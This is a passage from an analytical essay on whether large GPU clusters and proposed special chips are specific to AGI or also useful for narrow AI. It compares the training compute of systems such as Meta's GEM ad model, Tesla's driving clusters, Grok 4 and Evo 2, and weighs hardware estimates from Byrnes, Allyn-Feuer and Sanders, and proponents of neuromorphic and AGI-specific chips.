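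Zhai and colleagues found that the older models stopped improving at about 200 billion parameters, while theirs kept improving as compute increased about a thousandfold. They fitted this formula to the prediction error *L* of their ranking models, where *C* is the training compute per day:

*L* = 0.549 − 0.0053 ln *C*

Each doubling of compute therefore reduces the error by about 0.0037. In the researchers' experience, a reduction of 0.001 generally improved the main user metrics by about 0.5%, so a doubling would improve them by nearly 2%. Each additional chip helps less as the cluster grows, because every doubling takes twice as many chips as the last. But more compute kept reducing the error throughout the range they tested.

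Meta then built a much larger model for advertising, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM), and trained it on thousands of GPUs, 16 times as many as before (Meta, 2025). In the second quarter of 2025, GEM increased ad conversions, such as purchases that follow from an ad, by 5% on Instagram and 3% in the Facebook feed. Meta uses GEM to teach hundreds of smaller models, which choose the ads because they can respond quickly enough while a page loads. A large cluster can therefore be useful even for a narrow product that has to run on a small model.

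By August 2026 GEM had trillions of parameters in its embedding tables and billions more in the rest of its network. According to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026), training it took several thousand latest-generation GPUs, and the total training compute had quadrupled in twelve months.

By a rough calculation, advertising can easily pay for a cluster of this size. At $40,000 per chip, the price in the earlier advertising example, 5,000 chips cost $0.2 billion. Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $64.6 billion, so a 0.1% increase sustained for a year would bring in about $0.26 billion. GEM's reported gains are in conversions, not revenue, and some of them came from a better design, but the cluster would be worth its price even if it accounted for only a small part of them.

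### The chips Meta bought for Reels

Meta's purchases show how easily hardware can move from narrow AI to general-purpose models. In the April 2024 podcast interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Meta's chief executive how he had known to buy so many H100s in about 2022, before the boom in language models. Zuckerberg said he thought it was because of Reels, the company's short videos. Facebook and Instagram had mostly ranked posts from people and pages a user already followed, choosing from thousands of items. To recommend videos from accounts a user didn't follow, Meta had to choose from hundreds of millions, and it didn't have enough GPUs to catch up with TikTok as quickly as he wanted.

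Zuckerberg decided to order twice as many GPUs as Reels and the feeds needed, in case something else came along. He expected the next need to involve training large models too, but probably for recommending content. Instead, the spare capacity turned out to be useful for Llama, Meta's family of language models.

To train general-purpose language models, Meta also adapted a line of servers first built for recommendation models. Meta's *Training large language models at scale* (2024) explains that the company had little time to develop new hardware, so its engineers modified Grand Teton, the successor to ZionEX, by letting the GPUs draw more power and giving them faster memory.

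The story is good evidence that a company would buy a very large number of GPUs for narrow purposes, but it doesn't show that any one narrow model needed them all in a single cluster. Meta (2024) planned to own 350,000 H100s by the end of that year. It had built two clusters of about 24,000 GPUs each, which together had about 14% as many GPUs as the planned fleet, and was using their design to train Llama 3. Zuckerberg told Patel that much of Meta's computing was used to train models for Reels and the feeds, and that inference was "a huge thing" because the company had so many users.

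Inference for recommendations has more in common with Google's search engine than with training. *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes how Meta's ad systems process millions of candidate ads per second. Different people's requests are largely independent, so the GPUs that handle them don't need fast links to thousands of others.

Meta has given only a rough idea of how it divides its spending between its core business and general AI. In January 2025 its finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that the core business would receive most of that year's capital spending. That share covered ordinary servers and buildings as well as AI chips. That October, according to a summary in Longport's *Meta Platforms (META) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Zuckerberg told investors that the core business and new AI products could both use a very large amount of compute.

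The balance may have shifted since then. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta launched what it called its first frontier model, and its costs rose by 68% from a year earlier while revenue rose by 26% (Meta, 2026). Legal settlements explain part of the increase, but capital spending also nearly doubled, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). These totals don't separate spending on chips that rank ads from spending on chips that train the frontier model. Even a complete breakdown would leave some cases unclear, such as a general-purpose model that Meta also used to improve its recommendations.

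### Driving and biology

Large narrow systems also exist outside the internet companies' main products. Hager, Bryant and colleagues noted in *Advances in Artificial Intelligence Require Progress Across all of Computer Science* (2017) that companies and governments were using some of the world's largest computing facilities to build predictive models for services such as driving directions and shopping recommendations.

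Self-driving cars provide a clearer case of tightly linked chips. In June 2021 Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, told a computer-vision conference that the company was training its driving networks on a cluster of 5,760 A100s. That was 45 times the number of A100s used in the ZionEX tests. The networks used video from a car's cameras to work out the positions and speeds of other vehicles. They had no use outside driving, so they were narrow in range as well as purpose.

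Driving also shows why a narrow system may need a large cluster for training but not for inference. Hager and colleagues point out that it hardly matters whether a search takes 0.2 or 0.4 seconds, but a car's driving system must respond on time. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels more than five metres in 0.2 seconds. Tesla therefore trains its networks in a data centre and runs them on a small computer in the car.

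AlphaFold 2, the best-known case in biology, used a much smaller cluster. DeepMind trained this 2021 version of its protein program on 128 TPU cores, or 64 chips, for about 11 days. The cores were tightly linked, since each worked on one example at a time and they had to combine their results at every step. AlphaFold 2 is also easier to classify as narrow than AlphaFold 3. It shows that biology can gain from linked accelerators, but it used too few of them to be much evidence about large clusters.

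### How far recommendation systems close the gap

GEM has most of what the search example lacks. Its training occupies thousands of accelerators at once, and they have to exchange data at every step. The chips are the same kind that companies buy for general-purpose models. PyTorch's *Generalized Dot-Product Attention* reports that Meta's engineers tested some of the software for GEM on Nvidia B200s in the company's own clusters. Tightly linked accelerators, as a class, are therefore useful for narrow AI.

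GEM's current task is to predict how people will respond to ads. It can't write a letter or play chess, so it is narrow by range, even though it learns from several apps and many kinds of data. Meta plans to extend it to ordinary posts and to have it support AI agents that work for advertisers. If Meta carries out these plans, a later version may be harder to classify, but ZionEX and Tesla's cluster would still be examples of narrow use.

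The clusters differ in some respects. The one that trains GEM has three levels of network: very fast links between the eight GPUs in a server, slower links between servers in the same zone of the data centre, and still slower links between zones. Meta therefore divides much of the work among groups of 128 to 256 GPUs. Chips exchange most of their data within these groups, and only smaller messages travel between zones. This means that training GEM requires fast links among a few hundred chips at a time, but slower links are enough among thousands. A network that connected every chip in a huge cluster at full speed might bring GEM little benefit.

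Software is harder to reuse than hardware. Some users have a few hundred recorded actions and others have tens of thousands, and padding the short histories to match the long ones could waste half the compute. Meta had to write its own versions of several programs designed for language models. These and other changes doubled the share of the GPUs' theoretical speed that went into useful calculation, to between 20% and 25%. GEM was already improving Meta's ads before Meta solved these efficiency problems.

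The largest remaining difference is the number of chips. GEM uses several thousand GPUs and Tesla's 2021 cluster had nearly 6,000, while developers train the leading general-purpose models on tens or hundreds of thousands.

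## Whether the very largest clusters still have a narrow use

Clusters of several thousand chips have narrow uses, but companies now build sites with more than a hundred times as much computing power. Perhaps nobody needs a site that large just to rank ads or steer cars. The largest narrow training runs are much smaller than the largest general ones. Whether that makes the biggest clusters specific to AGI depends on how quickly narrow training runs are catching up in size, and on whether AGI needs clusters that large.

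### Training compute of general and narrow models

Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI models and hardware, lists the training run of the 2025 language model Grok 4 as the largest of known size, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Estimates for the largest models of 2026 are more speculative. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, based on what the available hardware allows.

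Among the narrow fields, biology has the best records. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* puts the training compute of xTrimoPGLM-100B, a 2023 protein model, at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Evo 2, a 2025 DNA model, used a few times more. According to NVIDIA, it has up to 40 billion parameters and was trained on 8.85 trillion nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each item of data, which gives roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

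In other fields, one can estimate total training compute from the number of chips, their speed and the training time. If Meta trained GEM, its advertising model, on 5,000 Nvidia B200s for 100 days at the efficiency it reports, the total is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though the true figure could be several times higher or lower. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a weather model, for about four weeks on 32 TPU chips.

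| Field | Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Largest models | 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | Speculative estimate |
| General | Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Advertising | GEM | 2026 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Chips and assumed time |
| Genomes | Evo 2 | 2025 | 2 × 10²⁴ | Parameters and data |
| Proteins | xTrimoPGLM-100B | 2023 | 6 × 10²³ | Epoch AI's estimate |
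| Weather | GraphCast | 2023 | About 10²² | Chips and time |
| Games | AlphaZero (chess, first four hours) | 2017 | Under 10²² | Chips and time |

Grok 4 therefore used about 25 times as much compute as GEM, 250 times as much as Evo 2 and tens of thousands of times as much as the weather and chess models. Larger narrow models may exist. This comparison omits driving because the public figures are for Tesla's clusters, not its individual models.

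Epoch AI also searched for every publicly disclosed model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By mid-2025 it had found 33, none of them in biology, game playing or audio. But the search relied mainly on language-model rankings and large AI companies' releases, so it could easily have missed a model that a company uses only inside its own advertising system.

Three of the 33 are video generators: OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3. They are narrow by the standard that Morris and colleagues apply to Dall-E 2, but the European Commission counts making video from text as a sign of generality. Epoch AI describes its compute estimates for these three as speculative. If the estimates are right and video generators are narrow, narrow AI had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025.

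### How long each model would occupy a cluster

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is roughly the speed of an H100. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so suppose that 40% of this speed goes into useful calculation:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

A narrow model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy this cluster for about 7 hours, while a general model the size of Grok 4 would occupy it for about 145 days.

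The largest sites are now much bigger. Epoch AI measures them in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed. Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, the developer of Grok. Epoch AI projected that it would reach 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July 2026. At the same 40% of peak speed, it would perform 4.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

| Training run | 100,000 chips | 1.1 million chips |
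|---|---|---|
| Narrow model, 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours | 38 minutes |
| GEM, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6 days | 13 hours |
| Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 145 days | 13 days |
| Largest 2026 models, 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 376 days | 34 days |

Nobody would train a protein model on a million chips for 38 minutes, because each chip would have too little work between exchanges of data and would spend most of its time waiting. A laboratory would do better to use 10,000 chips for three days.

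It would also save a lot of money. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts the cost of a 10²⁴ FLOP run in the high millions of dollars. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, with about 700,000 H100 equivalents, cost roughly $35 billion, thousands of times as much. A biology company that bought such a site for its own models would leave it idle nearly all year.

### What the largest sites of 2026 are for

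Most of the companies that use the largest sites develop general-purpose models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says the chips are for training and operating frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. The table below gives Epoch AI's estimates for five of the largest sites. The figures for July and later were projections.

| Site | Users | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
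| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1.1 million (July 2026) |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 1.0 million (November 2026) |
| Prometheus | Meta | 1.0 million (October 2026) |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 0.8 million (June 2026) |
| Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | 0.7 million (June 2026) |

Cursor is the only one of these users with a single main product, a programming tool. That tool has a narrow purpose, but the range of tasks it handles is not narrow.

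Prometheus is the most likely of the five to do clearly narrow work, because Meta could use it for ads and Reels as well as for its general models. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of it does narrow work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Meta's general-AI laboratory had between 0.6 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide partly because Epoch AI doesn't know how Meta divides its chips between the laboratory and its other AI applications. The uses of Google's sites are also hard to separate. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* cites an estimate that only about half the capacity of Google's data centres around Columbus, Ohio, is for AI.

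A site's size is also only an upper limit on the size of a training cluster, because the owner may split the site into several clusters even if one network connects all the machines. Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives a practical reason for not using all of a company's GPUs in one run. OpenAI then had around 500,000 GPUs, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have tied up at least 200,000 of them for months. The company also needed GPUs for experiments and to answer its users.

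### Could narrow AI use a site that large?

Narrow AI companies could use a very large site by sharing it. In theory, Colossus 2 could complete a narrow training run of 10²⁴ FLOP every 38 minutes, or nearly 14,000 in a year, so many companies could split the cost. SpaceX already rents out part of its computing capacity, including to Anthropic and Google. Narrow products also need chips for inference. Epoch AI reports that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference, and a company with a popular narrow product might need more chips to run its model than to train it.

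This shows that the chips have narrow uses, but not that narrow AI gains from having a million of them in one cluster. A hundred separate sites of 11,000 chips each could do the same 14,000 training runs, and inference would work just as well there. So narrow users gain little from the size of the cluster, apart from any savings on buildings, power and staff.

The better evidence is a narrow system that needs a very large cluster to itself, and Tesla may have one. Converge Digest's *Tesla Activates Cortex 2 Data Center at GigaTexas* (2026) reports that Tesla's Cortex 1 cluster has the capacity of more than 100,000 H100s and that Cortex 2 has the capacity of more than 130,000. At 40% of its theoretical speed, Cortex 2 could train a model the size of Grok 4 in less than four months. Tesla uses the clusters for self-driving cars, robots and other AI work. Driving is narrow, but a robot meant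 for many kinds of physical work might not be, and the report doesn't say how Tesla divides the chips. The figures also don't show that a single training run occupies a whole cluster.

Even so, Tesla evidently thinks a mostly narrow business justifies more than 200,000 chips. The largest AI data centre in the world had about 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024, so narrow AI may be reaching that size less than two years later. Meanwhile, the size of the largest data centre has continued to double about every seven months.

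More compute also keeps improving Meta's recommendation models, and if GEM's training compute continues to quadruple every year, a GEM training run will match the size of Grok 4's in a little over two years. General models might stay ahead, since their compute has grown about fivefold a year. So a cluster of any fixed size could become useful to narrow AI within a few years, even if the largest cluster of the day is never useful to it.

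Many narrow fields probably won't have a use for the very largest clusters. Epoch AI found that the amount and quality of data limit progress in biology more than compute does, and that the field's largest training runs are about a hundred times smaller than those of frontier models. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov) found that biology models grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and more slowly afterwards. A company that has already used most of the known protein sequences can't get much from ten times as many chips.

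General models are running short of data too. Nesov expects that by 2028 the largest will have about a fifth of the data they could use, and by 2031 about a fifteenth. But a general model can learn from almost any text, image or program, so its developers have more options than someone who needs measurements of proteins.

Companies also sell general models for narrow work, such as answering one bank's customers. The clusters that trained those models are useful for narrow AI if "narrow" refers to a system's purpose, but not if it refers to its range, and a bank could usually manage with a smaller model. The most chips that a developer would choose to buy for a clearly narrow application is therefore probably between the several thousand used for GEM and the 130,000 in Cortex 2. A cluster of a million chips may have no narrow use today, but that would matter for the test only if AGI needed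 that many.

### Byrnes's case that AGI could run on one gaming PC

Steven Byrnes, who wrote *Foom & Doom 1*, thinks AGI needs very little hardware once people know how to build it. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC of that year could run human-level AGI at human speed, where "human-level" means able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimate applies about three years after the method becomes widely known, so the first AGI might need much more hardware.

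He uses the human brain as an upper limit. He starts from a report by Joe Carlsmith, who estimated how many signals pass through the brain's synapses, the connections between its cells.

1. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, and each passes on between 0.1 and 1 signals per second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals per second.
2. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal. Byrnes chooses 1, because he thinks a synapse does something very simple.
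3. The brain therefore does the equivalent of at most 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The PC's graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 4090, can do 8.3 × 10¹³.
4. A program could probably manage with much less, perhaps a hundredth, because it would not have to imitate individual brain cells. Byrnes compares this to multiplying two numbers on a laptop, which is far quicker than simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator that multiplies them.

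He doesn't justify the figure of a hundredth, but the PC is nearly fast enough without it. The argument depends more on the second step. With Carlsmith's highest values for synapses and FLOP per signal, the brain would do 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and matching it would take about 1,200 of the graphics cards.

Memory is a more serious problem. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit on the card. In 2024 he raised this to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, a man said to have memorised thousands of books. The new estimate is more than the card's 24 gigabytes, but Byrnes kept his original probabilities.

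Several commenters on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* thought Byrnes had counted the wrong thing. One argued that an efficient program needs access to all the brain's connections, however little information they hold, and that reading them fast enough would take 100 such cards. Another, an engineer who works on AI chips, allowed one byte for each of 68 trillion connections and estimated that this would take about 960 data-centre GPUs. Byrnes replied that a program need not copy the brain's connections one by one. Even if the commenters are right, a thousand chips are far fewer than the several thousand Meta uses for ads.

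Training could still require a large cluster. By Byrnes's figures, a brain does at most about 6 × 10²² FLOP in its first 20 years. That is about 1/8,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4, and a cluster of 1,000 H100s could do it in less than two days. Today's language models need vastly more practice than a person, and Byrnes says he has no good explanation for the difference. Evolution may have built so much into the brain that childhood is only the last stage of its training. Byrnes thinks a small team could reproduce what evolution supplied by trial and error.

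The main weakness of Byrnes's case is that nobody has found the algorithm. He thinks the most likely way he could be wrong is that researchers will miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with scale. If they were still missing it several years after building AGI, the hardware requirement would stay high.

### The case from scaling

The opposing case is that AGI may come from continuing to scale up current methods, which would require even larger clusters than developers have now. Leading language models have become much more capable as their training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and no other approach has come as close to AGI.

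Windows on Theory's *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) assumed for the sake of argument that AGI needed only scale, then asked how much. It considered models of 10 to 100 trillion parameters and stressed how uncertain the requirement was. Nesov estimates that the largest models of 2026 have about 10 trillion parameters and use 1.3 trillion of them to produce each piece of text. These models can do far more than those of 2022, which supports the argument from scaling, but they are not AGI by the stricter definitions.

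More compute has not always produced a better model, though. According to Transformer, OpenAI used less compute for the first stage of training GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and got a better model by putting more effort into later training and better algorithms. Grok 4 had an unusually large training run but was not clearly better than smaller models of the time. Scale evidently helps, but researchers can also reach the same capability with less compute.

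Those discoveries may need large clusters. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Finding a method that works on a thousand chips might take years of experiments on a hundred thousand. Byrnes expects otherwise. He argues that people do far more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones, so a university or a start-up could find the crucial algorithm and reach human level with the hardware it already has.

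Whether AGI requires very large clusters also depends on the deadline. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would take about four years to train a model the size of Grok 4, against 145 days for 100,000. That is too slow for someone who needs AGI by 2028, but not for someone who can wait until 2040, who would also benefit from faster chips in the meantime. Developers can also connect several smaller sites, though this is less efficient. Scaling supports the claim that the fastest known route needs very large clusters, but the necessity condition is met only if every feasible route needs them.

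### A 2023 forecast that AGI needs far more compute

A much higher estimate of the brain's computing power leads to the opposite conclusion from Byrnes's. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, at least a million times his upper limit. Matching one brain would take 250,000 to 2.5 million H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed. If AGI needed that much, running even one copy would take one of the largest computing sites in the world.

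They were not confident that it would. They gave an 80% chance that AGI's computing requirement lies within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's in either direction, so the low end of their range is about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, or 25 H100s. Their forecast was also for something harder to achieve than AGI alone, namely machines that do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. They arrived at 0.4% by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps, including a 60% chance that someone invents the algorithms, a 16% chance that running costs fall far enough and a 46% chance that companies produce enough chips and power.

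The forecast runs to 2043, but the evidence since 2023 counts against its high estimate of the compute required. A language model does about two operations per active parameter for each token, a piece of text roughly the length of a short word. A model with Nesov's 1.3 trillion active parameters would need 2.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to produce 100 tokens per second. That is hundreds of thousands of times less than the brain estimate and below even the 10¹⁶ at the bottom of the range. In practice, a model of this size needs dozens of chips to hold its parameters, but those chips can serve many people at once. Models like this already handle day-long software tasks.

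Costs have also fallen faster than hardware alone would allow. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected hardware to become at most about 100 times as efficient in 15 years. Epoch AI finds that the price of reaching a given level of performance with a language model has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, largely because of better software. According to a reader's comment on *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Anthropic paid about $22 an hour for AI systems that did AI safety research, just under the $25 limit in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast.

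These models still can't do everything a person can, and the missing abilities might take much more compute. But they would have to take hundreds of thousands of times more for the 2023 brain estimate to be right about AGI. If Byrnes is closer to the truth, large clusters fail both conditions, because AGI doesn't need them and Meta and Tesla already use them for narrow AI. If AGI needs a million chips in one cluster, only the chips beyond what a narrow business would buy are specific to AGI, and that number will shrink as narrow systems grow.

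## Chips and other hardware proposed for general intelligence

No chip or other device proposed for AGI clearly meets both conditions. Demand for computer graphics, image recognition and voice search led to the chips used for today's general-purpose models. Engineers have also proposed chips specifically for general intelligence, but these would mainly make AI faster or cheaper to run, which would help narrow systems too. A device that could do something no computer can, and a scanner detailed enough to copy a brain, each come closer to meeting one of the conditions.

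### GPUs and TPUs

A GPU computes the colours of millions of pixels by doing the same few calculations for all of them at once. Neural networks also repeat simple arithmetic on a huge scale, so researchers could train them on chips bought for graphics. Image recognition was one of the first big successes. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that GPUs supplied the computing for deeper networks, and that the error rate in one image-recognition contest fell from 26% to 3.5% in the years after 2011.

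Google developed the TPU because it was worried about how much computing speech recognition would need. Its engineers had considered special chips as early as 2006, but few programs needed them, and those that did could run almost for free on spare computers. In 2013 the engineers projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, recognising their speech with neural networks would require Google to double its data centres. Google then designed, built and installed the first TPUs in 15 months. People never used voice search quite that much, according to DatacenterDynamics' *google opens up about its tensor processing unit*, but Google went ahead with the chip anyway.

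The core of the first TPU is a grid of 256 by 256 units, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The 65,536 units each do two operations 700 million times a second, so the chip can perform about 92 trillion operations per second. It works with 8-bit whole numbers, which are less precise than the numbers used in training but usually precise enough to run a trained model. Multiplying them takes about a sixth of the energy of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers.

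Jouppi and colleagues measured six applications that made up 95% of the TPU's work. They included part of Google's translation system, an image recogniser, the Go program AlphaGo and RankBrain, which helped rank search results. On average the TPU ran these applications 15 to 30 times as fast as a GPU or an ordinary processor of the time. The GPU was slower partly because it is most efficient when processing many requests together, and Google's users wouldn't wait while it collected them.

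The first TPU could only run models, so Google still bought GPUs to train them. Later TPUs can do both. GPUs and TPUs can largely replace each other, so AGI doesn't need either one in particular. Both also have obvious narrow uses, and companies still buy such chips for mostly narrow purposes. In November 2026, a South Korean state fund approved 2.2 trillion won (about €1.45 billion) for Hyundai to buy some 20,000 AI chips, which it will use to train AI for self-driving cars and robots (WATTBA, *Zuid-Koreaans staatsfonds helpt Hyundai aan 20.000 AI-chips voor robots en zelfrijdende auto's*, 2026).

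Some people in the industry think AGI already exists, which would mean today's chips are enough. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither defined the term. Huang also has a financial interest in the claim, because Nvidia sells the chips. But OpenAI has relied mainly on GPUs, so anyone who accepts the claim would find it hard to argue that AGI needs a special chip.

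### James's design for an AGI chip

A more ambitious idea is to build general intelligence into the chip itself. *The Why, What and How of Artificial General Intelligence Chip Development* (James, 2020) sketches a processor with several kinds of core. Some would convert signals from cameras, microphones and other sensors into a common form and pick out basic features such as movement. Others would learn from these features, with separate units for logic, arithmetic, memory and rules. Decision cores would combine the results and choose an action, and a timing core would track the order of events. Unlike most AI chips, it could rewire the connections between its artificial neurons, and it could run several types of network and several learning methods at the same time.

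James argues that software alone can't make AGI small and efficient enough. His example is a robot footballer, which has to see, decide and move in real time on a limited supply of energy. The human brain does all this on about 20 watts.

This is a good reason to want such a chip in a robot, but it only weakly supports the claim that AGI requires one. A system in a data centre doesn't have to be small, and Morris and colleagues exclude physical tasks from their definition of AGI. Most of James's own tests don't depend on the chip either. In one, a person goes on a virtual date with the system, which passes if the person wants a second date in real life. A language model running on ordinary GPUs could attempt this test.

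The chip would also have narrow uses. James says its blocks could form one kind of network for recognising objects in images, or another for forecasting the weather. A camera maker probably wouldn't pay for the whole chip because, as he acknowledges, most commercial products don't need much generality. But it would want any part that recognised images using less power than existing chips. If the complete chip were expensive enough, it might meet the graded version of the uselessness condition, but the inventions inside it would not.

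James's design appears never to have been built. IEEE CAS's *AGI Chips*, an undated lecture abstract from an engineering society, presents the field as a vision and a roadmap.

### The AGI board

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, has pursued a design with a more specific purpose. He and Rachel St. Clair, head of the chip company Simuli, discussed new hardware for AGI at the 2022 AGI Conference. Around that time, Simuli and Goertzel's organisation SingularityNET announced plans for an "AGI board", which SingularityNET's spin-off TrueAGI would use to sell AI services to businesses.

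Goertzel's team is building Hyperon, a software system that it hopes will become AGI. Goertzel's *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) describes its memory as a metagraph, a network of linked items in which links can themselves have links. To answer a question, the software has to find patterns in this network, such as a chain of facts that connects a symptom to a disease. According to Silicon Semiconductor's *SingularityNET and Simuli.ai partner*, one chip on the board would have two standard search methods built in:

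- Breadth-first search checks everything one link away from the starting point, then everything two links away, and so on.
- Depth-first search follows one chain of links as far as it goes, then backs up and tries another.

A second chip, which Simuli had already developed, would process complex patterns with fewer processors than usual.

The case for the board depends on Hyperon, or something like it, being the way to AGI. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) argue in *OpenCog Hyperon* that language models are too simple in design to reach AGI. Goertzel says the core of the problem is finding the right architectures and algorithms, but he wants the board because without suitable hardware they "can't run efficiently enough to have practical impact". The board is therefore necessary only if ordinary chips would be too slow at any affordable scale, and nobody has shown this.

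The condition that the hardware be useless for narrow AI looks even harder to meet. Both search methods are decades old and common in ordinary software. A bank could use a fast graph-search chip for the narrow task of tracing payments through chains of accounts. Goertzel himself thinks methods developed for AGI are already sometimes the best way to solve practical problems, even compared with simple narrow techniques.

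The board doesn't seem to have reached the market. In October 2023, Goertzel and colleagues described a chip of this kind as still in development. A later promotional profile in LA Weekly, *Rachel St. Clair and Simuli Combine Human Mind with Hyperdimensional Computing*, doesn't mention the board. It describes a Simuli system, due for full release in 2027, that compresses data and computes with it in compressed form, and compression is a narrow use.

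SingularityNET has made a separate agreement with the chip company Tenstorrent. In the first phase, the two companies use Tenstorrent's existing chips, which also train neural networks and run language models. In the second, they test those chips in robots. They plan to design chips specifically for AGI only in the third phase. Hyperon has reached early testing without its special hardware.

### Neuromorphic machines

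Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's cells and connections more closely than GPUs do. Many use spiking neurons, which add up incoming signals and send a pulse only when the total passes a threshold. This can save energy because most of the neurons are idle most of the time.

Some designs also do arithmetic where they store the network's parameters. James describes a grid of wires with an adjustable resistor at each crossing. The voltages on the rows represent the inputs, and each resistor's setting represents a parameter. The current through each resistor is the product of the two, and the currents in a column add up by themselves. The grid therefore calculates a weighted sum, the basic operation of a neural network, without moving the parameters to a separate processor. But the resistors vary, drift and wear out, so the results contain errors.

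Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When Brain-inspired AI Meets AGI*, hope that brain-inspired chips will lead to general hardware for AGI, because the brain handles many kinds of information at once and adapts to new situations. The uses they list are narrow. Researchers have tried IBM's TrueNorth, Intel's Loihi and similar chips on image and speech recognition, robots and self-driving vehicles. In a press release on TechPowerUp, SpiNNcloud Systems, which makes the brain-inspired computer SpiNNaker2, named drug discovery, defence and smart cities among its markets.

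Energy use is the best argument that AGI needs neuromorphic chips. Suppose an AGI ran on 1,000 GPUs that each used one kilowatt, including cooling. Together they would use a megawatt, about 50,000 times what a brain uses, and at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity would cost $100 an hour. That is more than most jobs pay, but a laboratory that wants to build the first AGI could afford it. If AGI had to be cheap enough to replace most workers, the case for neuromorphic chips would be stronger, unless ordinary chips and software became efficient enough first.

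Some machines go further and use living cells. Tech Times UK's *Singapore Unveils 20-Unit Biological Computer Rack Using About 16 Million Neurons* (2026) reports on a rack of computers that combine human neurons with silicon hardware. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 5,000 times as many as the rack. The article suggests uses in robotics, cybersecurity and medical research. Living neurons might one day do something that silicon can't do at a reasonable cost, but the computers' makers are already looking for customers who would use them for narrow tasks.

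### How much speed an unusual chip could add

People on an online forum discussed the more general possibility that AGI will depend on some unusual chip. One described cases ranging from AGI that runs well on widely available hardware, with a custom chip making it perhaps 10% faster, to AGI that runs a trillion times faster on a room-sized quantum computer that only one company can build. A reader replied that custom hardware would probably be less than 10 times as fast as what the major AI companies already use, and that more than 100 times would be surprising.

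The writer admitted to having done little research and offered only guesses. Unusual hardware might reduce energy use by many orders of magnitude, but would probably make less difference in other respects. The writer put the chance of an overwhelming gain from quantum computing at under 5%. A 100-fold gain from a custom chip seemed more plausible, because even a GPU does far fewer things at once than a brain.

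The first TPU outperformed the GPU of its day by more than a factor of 10. Nvidia has since built units for neural-network arithmetic into its own GPUs, so the next specialised chip has less room to improve on GPUs.

Suppose AGI could run on 1,000 custom chips. If each were 10 times as fast as a GPU, 10,000 GPUs could do the same work, assuming it divided well among them. If each were 100 times as fast, the work would take 100,000 GPUs, which the largest developers have. Even a 100-fold gain would therefore make the custom chip very valuable without meeting the necessity condition. If each were a trillion times as fast, the work would take a million billion GPUs, and the custom chips would be the only option.

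A chip designed for a single AGI algorithm might well be useless for anything else. In a 2020 list of developments that could matter before AGI arrives, Kokotajlo considers the possibility that researchers will know how to build AGI but have to wait for expensive chips made for its particular design. He calls this a "hardware underhang", the opposite of a hardware overhang. Such a chip would be the most plausible conventional hardware specific to AGI. But to meet the test, it would have to run the algorithm far better than GPUs do, and narrow systems would have to have no use for the algorithm or for anything similar enough to run on the chip.

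### If human understanding is not computable

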